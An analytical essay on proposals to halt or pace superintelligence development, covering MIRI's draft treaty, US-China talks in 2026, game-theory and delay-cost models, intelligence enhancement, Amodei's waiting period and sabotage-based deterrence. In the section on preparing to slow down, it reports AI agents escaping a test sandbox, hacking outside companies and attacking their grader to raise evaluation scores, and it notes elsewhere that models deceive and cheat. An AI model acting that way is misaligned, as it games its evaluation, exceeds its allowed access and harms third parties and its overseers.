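China claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. If the agreement treated Taiwan as an outsider, members would normally have to refuse to sell it chip-making equipment, which would gradually run down the world's main source of AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement modelled on Taiwan's nuclear one, in which it would accept both routine and challenge inspections without joining the agreement.

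The nuclear arrangement is a good precedent because China has accepted it for decades. But nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, whereas the draft agreement also gives American and Chinese officials duties such as interviewing researchers. Taiwan would probably resist letting Chinese officials question engineers at TSMC, its largest chip maker, and China might object if only Americans questioned them. Inspectors from other countries could be used in Taiwan instead, provided that China trusted their findings.

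### The path in stages

Appendix C of the draft describes how governments could build up to a full halt. Scher and colleagues present it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | Main steps | Effect on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders; promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; research on verification | None |
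| 2 | Secure channels between officials; yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems and on data centres | Advance notice |
| 3 | Negotiations on the full set of limits; trials of chip monitoring | None yet |
| 4 | The agreement takes effect | Prohibited above the limit |
| 5 | Work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power | Still prohibited |
| 6 | Development of superintelligence using the solutions found | Allowed under safeguards |

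Companies could keep building larger models throughout the first three stages, although Scher and colleagues argue that nothing short of a halt is acceptable. The plan is consistent with that view only if the fourth stage begins before anyone builds something dangerous. Appendix C sets no dates and would not force governments to move to the next stage. The first American and Soviet limits on missile launchers took less than three years to negotiate, but START took nine. Nine years of talks starting now would end after all the median dates that Scher and colleagues cite for AI that automates AI research. A government that accepted their argument would need to attach deadlines to the stages, or agree to freeze the size of training runs during the talks.

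In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they want supporters of a ban to work with people who disagree with them about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars or AI in schools. They fear the coalition would fall apart if its members had to agree on all of these issues first. They point out that during the Cold War each side considered the other a terrible threat, but Washington and Moscow could set up a direct line because they treated nuclear war as a separate danger.

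This is sensible advice for a public campaign, but governments often reach agreement by trading concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Stage 1 already combines AI safety with cyberwarfare. Combining issues does little harm if the training limits can go ahead even when talks on the other issues fail.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had taken a few steps from the first two stages. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed on 20 September that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up the alert channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

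The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has replaced it with "super intelligence". The name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the book's sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls the talks an "AI Dialogue".

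Trump's position shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'"). After the Washington summit he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explains that he wanted to preserve America's lead. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, "Trump says AI risks can be managed"). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations").

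China has sounded more favourable to regulation but has not proposed a halt. Mills reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance reports that they discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not go into a specific definition. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between the two countries about AI and nuclear weapons.

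The alert channel is one of the measures Scher and colleagues wanted governments to adopt immediately. But EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The dialogue includes exchanges on how to test models before release, but no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Declaring data centres, announcing large training runs in advance and testing ways to monitor chips would show more serious progress towards a ban.

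### Public opinion

Many Americans already favour caution. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's polling, in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

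The 64 percent who agreed with the statement did not commit themselves to closing research programmes, admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres or bombing a country that refuses the ban. People can agree that a product should be safe before anyone makes it without accepting those measures. Support for the draft agreement could be much lower once voters heard its terms.

### Would leaders sign if they understood the danger?

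On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that nations would not reject a ban "if they understand the threat". This is hard to test, because they could always conclude that a leader who refused had not understood. The behaviour of AI executives is some evidence against their claim. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he now runs OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that governments, unlike companies, can stop their rivals. But Altman's example shows that someone can take the danger seriously and still decide to build.

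Sceptics think governments would be unwilling to stop alone. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when a pause would serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which supports a ban. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing control of the AI reduces both states' payoffs by *C*, which may be much larger than 1.

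The trade-off is easiest to see in a simplified version with two equally capable states, where losing the race is worth nothing. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it causes a catastrophe with probability *r* and otherwise wins, so racing is worth (1 − *r*) − *rC*. Keeping the pause is better if

*C* > (0.5 − *r*) ÷ *r*

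At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a leader should keep the pause if the catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as winning would be good. At 1 percent, it would have to be more than 49 times as bad. If the risk is above 50 percent, as the book argues it is, pausing is always better. Two leaders who understand the same argument could therefore make opposite choices because they estimate the risk differently.

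A leader who expects the rival to cheat has less reason to pause. If the rival's project would kill everyone anyway and a second project added no further risk, pausing would save nobody and give up any chance of winning, so the leader would race however terrible the catastrophe. If a second project did add risk, a sufficiently frightened leader would still pause. In the full model, the state that is behind may also race to overtake one that has paused. Roussel and colleagues conclude that there is currently limited room for a moratorium, though they expect it to grow as governments become more worried.

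MIRI proposes verification to address the fear of cheating. Verification would make racing in secret less attractive if the methods worked and neither country used its veto to block inspections.

In *The Coalition*, MIRI also considers a case in which not all leaders accept the book's argument. MIRI finds it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other governments and companies would range from supportive to hostile. MIRI argues that rivals can still cooperate when the threat is serious enough, as some have in wartime. But a hesitant country might agree to talks and still refuse intrusive inspections or the loss of its AI industry.

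The wartime alliances that MIRI lists were also short. The longest of the seven lasted ten years, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists went back to fighting each other once Japan was defeated. A ban might have to last for decades. The danger from superintelligence would also last that long, which could hold the coalition together, but if the ban worked, new leaders would see no disasters to remind them why their predecessors had signed it.

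Each side would also have to believe that the other was not using the ban to get ahead. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that China would need to see that the United States was trying to prevent a danger rather than gain an advantage. That will be difficult while the United States restricts China's access to chips and describes its own AI policy as a way to stay ahead.

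## Government power, lost benefits and how the ban would end

Governments that joined the ban would also have to defend it to their citizens. The ban would give officials new powers over chips and researchers, delay any benefits of more capable AI, and last for an unknown number of years.

### Whether enforcement leads to a police state

Critics such as Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose worry more about the government power a long ban could create than about the first inspections. Barnett compares the incentive to cheat with that of tax havens, which governments have never managed to abolish because a country gains by becoming one. A country that alone built advanced AI could gain far more. Training also keeps getting cheaper. He thinks human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which costs around a million dollars and is the training limit in the draft agreement.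 The authorities would have to watch ever smaller sets of computers, so he expects a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state. Belrose fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page of the book's online resources, they guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", which they don't want. Like Barnett, they expect enforcement to become more intrusive as algorithms improve, which is one reason they want governments to act soon. The research ban would slow those improvements, but it is also the part of the plan that interferes most with personal freedom.

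Controls on chips alone look fairly ordinary. Astral Codex Ten compares them to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register with the government and submit to inspections. Those rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but they have not created a surveillance state. The blog estimates that its preferred controls would move the AI chip industry from about the middle to the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying their regulation is.

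This is a good defence of inspecting factories and data centres, but it does not cover the research ban. The plan that Astral Codex Ten defends would make companies publish their algorithms, while the draft agreement would punish people for publishing them. Questioning scientists about their work and restricting what they teach are closer to wartime secrecy than to drug regulation.

The United States almost stopped building nuclear power plants after the 1970s, and governments have kept human cloning from becoming a practice, both without a police state. These precedents are somewhat reassuring, but they cover about fifty years at most, and neither technology became several times cheaper every year.

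### Whether superintelligence would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous to freedom. If a private company built and aligned a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. A ban would give societies time to set up institutions before superintelligence is built.

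This reply is meant for people who think alignment might succeed. It adds little for a reader who accepts the book's central claim, because if nobody can align a superintelligence, nobody will rule the world with one. For that reader, the case for the ban rests on the threat of extinction.

MIRI's comparison also depends on superintelligence being likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ban has a 2 percent chance of producing a lasting dictatorship and an aligned superintelligence has a 20 percent chance. If the chance of an aligned superintelligence in the coming decades is 50 percent, the risk of dictatorship without the ban is 10 percent, five times the risk with it. If that chance is only 5 percent, the risk without the ban is 1 percent, and the ban is the greater threat to freedom. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near therefore has no reason to accept the comparison.

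A reader concerned about government power might still worry about weaker AI. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, a regime that wanted to last would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside rivals, internal resistance and political change. No state has come close, but advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons might make it possible. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, says that in 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The ban would keep such tools from improving much, but it would not take existing models away from governments.

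Scher and colleagues suggest three safeguards: shared control by several countries, narrowly defined powers, and transparency. Shared control would make it harder for one government to use the international inspectors against another. It would do little to protect dissidents from their own government, since neither the United States nor China would have much reason to object if the other used its domestic agency to harass its own citizens. Dissidents would have to rely on domestic courts and legislatures, which are weak in some member states.

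The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), warns that authorities created for an emergency rarely dissolve themselves. Its main example is the Soviet state, which Marxist theory expected to wither away but which gave Stalin the means of repression. Drago and Laine would rather remove the reasons for central control by spreading AI widely and investing in defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper than any defence against them, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may get there first. Drago and Laine's defences would be useful under a ban too, but most of them protect against people who misuse AI, and protection from a superintelligence pursuing its own goals would still depend on alignment.

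### The cost of delay

Under the ban, people would keep today's models, smaller training runs and the exceptions for medicine and other specific uses, but they would lose the improvements that larger general models might bring. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that he might allow one exception to his moratorium, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and not on text from the internet, but that he would drop it if it complicated matters at all. He and Soares acknowledge that caution can kill, and write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that the US Food and Drug Administration seems to cause more deaths by delaying good drugs than it prevents by blocking dangerous ones.

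The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies that kind of reasoning to AI itself. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that went well to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He considers only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if everyone's risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability *x* of killing everyone increases their life expectancy when

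(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

A government can also wait and launch later. Let *r* be the risk that a launch today kills everyone, *d* the share of the remaining risk that each year of waiting removes, and *m* the chance that a person dies of something else in a given year. The chance that someone alive today lives until a launch in *t* years and survives it is

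(1 − *m*)ᵗ × (1 − *r*(1 − *d*)ᵗ)

Bostrom's 40 years of remaining life correspond to an *m* of 2.5 percent, which gives:

| Risk today (*r*) | Yearly reduction (*d*) | Launch now | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 71% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 47% |
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 43% | 29% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 64% | 46% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 95% | 10% | 5% | 52% | 45% |

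At a 10 percent risk, an immediate launch is best for people alive today, even if research makes AI safer fairly quickly. At 95 percent, waiting is much better for them. Bostrom's fuller model gives similar results. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent, 9.4 years for 50 percent and 15.5 years for 95 percent. All of these delays are far shorter than the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. At this death rate, only 13 percent of today's population would still be alive after eighty years. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best only when the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it.

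Bostrom's calculation makes short delays look more harmful than they are because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population. The gap closes over several decades as today's population ages. Waiting one year is worthwhile if *r* × *d* is greater than about *m* × (1 − *r*), where *m* is the annual death rate. With *r* and *d* both at 10 percent, the left side is 1 percent. The right side is 2.25 percent with Bostrom's death rate, which favors launching at once, but only about 0.7 percent with the actual rate, which favors waiting.

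The calculation also assumes that people who die of old age before a launch lose as much as people whom the launch kills. This assumption matters little if success brings 1,400 years of life, but a great deal if it brings twenty. Bostrom also points out that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young, who can wait longer.

Bostrom's most important omission is future generations, whom he leaves for later work. Including them favours much longer delays, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay would only make some of them wait. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises this omission and objects that most people would never accept such a gamble for a longer life. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves imply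 a policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, including a strong control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

Delay has another drawback, even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so waiting prolongs people's exposure to them. If those dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the risk would add up to about 8 percent over eighty years. That would cancel most of the benefit of avoiding a 10 percent risk from AI, but little of the benefit of avoiding a 95 percent risk.

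Scientific progress in general is also worth considerable risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of a year of science against the danger that it brings forward an age of man-made biological catastrophes. In its baseline model, the year is worth having if such catastrophes would add less than about 0.2 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of dying. A ban on AI would stop only one field, so it should sacrifice fewer benefits than stopping all of science. That difference shrinks as other scientists come to depend more on better general-purpose AI.

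A government could make delay less harmful by protecting medical research. In Bostrom's model, a longer delay would be worthwhile if treatments developed without superintelligence could slow ageing, because more people alive today would survive until the delay ended. The draft's exception for medical AI is useful for this reason, as well as for making the ban popular.

### Conditions for lifting the ban

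Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed an agreement that could last for decades and that leaders could end sooner. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving alignment-related problems for years
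- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop it

Leaders might also require progress on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

The ban itself makes the first two conditions difficult to meet. Researchers build a track record by testing their methods, and the agreement prevents them from making more capable models to test. They could show that they understand existing systems thoroughly, but sceptics could still say that a superintelligence would be different, and the book's own argument about Before and After supports them.

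The American and Chinese vetoes also make the ban more likely to continue, since whichever country was behind in AI could use its veto to keep the ban in place indefinitely. Each added condition for lifting the ban gives opponents of lifting it another reason to refuse. Temporary bans sometimes end on time. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines within about two years. But Germany's three-month suspension of its older nuclear reactors in 2011 became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. Bostrom fears that an AI pause could also become permanent.

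The ban could also end badly if governments abandoned it because it was failing. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the ban ended suddenly, companies could use all the chips made during the ban for training, and AI might advance faster than it would have without a pause. Raising the training limit in steps, with tests after each one, would reduce that danger if governments still had time.

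### Raising human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will need a way out, because eventually researchers will probably find more efficient methods or somebody will evade the ban. They would prefer to use biotechnology to make some people much more intelligent, so that those people can solve alignment. This idea comes from the book and its resources and is not one of the draft agreement's conditions.

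In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think alignment is solvable, but that even the best scientists are too easily convinced by their own theories and usually learn better only when an experiment fails. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might recognise when they did not have a solution. Others would have more reason to trust them than an AI, because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan to enhance people's intelligence very uncertain and want governments to explore other options too. They say it cannot work alongside a race to build AI, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades.

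tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, supports human intelligence amplification (HIA) with a "reversal test". Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce existential risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, at least under a ban that stops clever people from building AI faster. It says nothing about whether anyone can raise intelligence enough to solve alignment.

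Present methods are far from that. Some companies already help parents choose among embryos by genetic scores, including scores related to intelligence. If a score explains a tenth of the variation in IQ, the scores of siblings differ with a standard deviation of

15 × √(0.1 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.4 points

The highest-scoring of ten embryos is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so choosing it would gain around 5 points. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Larger gains would require editing many genes at once or selecting over several generations of cells in a laboratory, and nobody has shown that either is safe in humans.

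Another reason for doubt is "Algernon's law", which holds that if a simple change made people more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses this law and describes ways around it, such as selecting for intelligence far more strongly than nature did. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up, but no existing treatment makes a healthy adult dramatically more intelligent.

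Reproductive methods are slow even if they work. A commenter on *New cause area*, a proposal to fund such research, notes that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. An *FAQ* in favour of reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction, concedes that the technology is almost useless if human-level AI arrives within 15 years. A successful ban would provide enough time, but it would have to hold for the whole period. If the methods take 10 years to develop, the children take 25 years to grow up and their research takes another 20, the ban would have to last 55 years. If it failed at the rate at which new states acquired nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would have less than a 2 percent chance of lasting that long without a failure.

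Many people also find the idea repellent. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. *Nina Panickssery's Shortform* describes the disgust and moral disapproval that followed a New York Times article about embryo selection at the company Orchid. Commenters on *How to make superbabies* discuss how a small, much more intelligent population would get on with everyone else.

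The word "eugenics" covers both forced sterilisation and parents' free choices, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not propose force. But a public programme to produce alignment researchers would differ from ordinary embryo selection, because it would create children for a task they had not chosen and might refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it reasonable to fear that the enhanced researchers would seize power. They hope to prevent this by starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and placing them in well-designed institutions. Adults could consent to this, but the first step could not be applied to embryos, because nobody can check whether an embryo is altruistic.

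Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can support the ban but reject enhancement, and leave the argument about enhancement until the immediate danger has passed. A government that rejected enhancement would need another reason to expect alignment to be solved during the ban. Ordinary researchers would have more time and could study existing models, but the most promising alignment results of 2026 came from AI agents, and the ban would stop those agents from improving.

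## Other plans: conditional pauses, deterrence and joint projects

A government that considers a decades-long ban too great a burden could choose a plan that slows AI development for a shorter time, or one that lets a single approved project build superintelligence. The plans differ in what triggers a stop, who must comply and what must be verified. Their outcomes would also differ if alignment proved very hard or one party cheated.

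MIRI compared some of the options in May 2025. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe four ways the world might handle advanced AI, and rate how much of each danger would remain:

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
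| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means conditions that nobody can later reverse, such as a worldwide authoritarian regime. An "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development. Governments could build it before they decide to use it.

These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would lower the high ratings in the first column. The low rating for war under a halt looks optimistic, since MIRI's later draft agreement allows military strikes on states that refuse to stop.

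### Preparing to slow down

The mildest plan is to prepare ways to slow AI and decide later whether to use them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its training. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

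The signatories of the open letter ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They write that the world lacks such tools today, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures by the day after publication and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. He also cites a tally from the evening of publication, when 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed.

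The letter sets no conditions that would trigger a slowdown, and it is not binding. The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposes stopping. They could sign the same text because they were asking only for the ability to act. That request is close to MIRI's proposal for an off switch, which Barnett and Scher thought should be uncontroversial even among people who doubt that a halt is necessary.

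Soares welcomed the letter as progress but called it too soft. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He also objected to the letter's mention of security measures and oversight, because he thinks neither would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agrees that Soares's wording is better, but thinks far fewer people would have signed a letter that included the word "stop". A reader of his post doubts that the letter will have much effect on US policy, and compares the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little political influence.

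### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, has since proposed a slowdown that would begin now. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The other is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

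His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

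Amodei also proposes making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

The effect is clearest in Barak's example, where the time to build each model keeps halving from eight months and the whole series lasts sixteen. If each new model also has to wait *w* months before it can help, *n* generations take

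16 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) + *w* × *n* months

The second term grows without limit, so the acceleration can no longer finish in sixteen months. However short the building time became, a 90-day wait would limit development to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to 26.

In practice the delay would be smaller than the formula suggests, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development:

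| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide distributions. The top row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

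Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days because of pressure from competition and investors. Anthropic says that delaying training of its next model by six weeks freed staff who helped find and fix over 18,000 security issues. But Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

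In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) uses the same image as Scher, a car nearing a cliff in fog, and compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach a critical level of capability, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

### Objections to pacing

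Amodei's plan would bind companies under American law, and outside evaluators could check compliance by examining how a few companies use their newest models. That would be much easier than finding chips all over the world, although the evaluators would still have to distinguish capability research from ordinary programming. But a foreign company could ignore the waiting period. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China while keeping export controls, and thinks the American lead leaves enough time for reasonable precautions. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would probably take many years, far longer than the lead, so the plan needs an international agreement.

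The government can use its power to block a model only if someone decides that the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over every decision, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He would rather cap the computation that companies may use for AI research. Scher and colleagues chose limits on training computation for much the same reason.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not specify what evidence would change the company's mind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument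 for his claim that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

Amodei's best answer to MIRI is that researchers could now make good use of extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes even one or two extra years of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

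This objection to a ban would have been reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, researchers could study them for years before needing more capable ones. The draft agreement would leave those models running, though its limits on post-training and research would have to allow experiments on them.

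Other critics think Amodei wants too much regulation, or don't trust him to write it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said in September that companies were free to slow down but should be disciplined by product liability rather than a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it cannot ensure safety alone, and it would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

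In response to the November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. He argued that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei is writing about frontier models, so how far this objection applies depends on how a law would define them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic in the National Review post *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

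Other AI companies have been more supportive. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their proposal would limit how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's waiting period limits only how quickly it improves. The companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

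### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, expect rival states to restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

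Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to gain dominance through AI endangers every other country if it loses control of the AI, and may be able to dominate its rivals completely if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project whether or not they expect alignment to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be relatively easy, for example by secretly degrading training runs or physically damaging data centres. A state that expects such an attack has little reason to try to gain dominance this way.

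States have considered this kind of prevention before. The United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, and both countries built large nuclear arsenals. These cases suggest that leaders will consider sabotage, but they give less support to the claim that the threat of it will stop a determined rival.

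Under the draft agreement, members take protective action in response to a breach of published limits, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Sabotage under MAIM has neither safeguard. Each government decides for itself when a rival's project has become threatening, and the attacked state, which has accepted no rule, may strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce that danger by having governments explain in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

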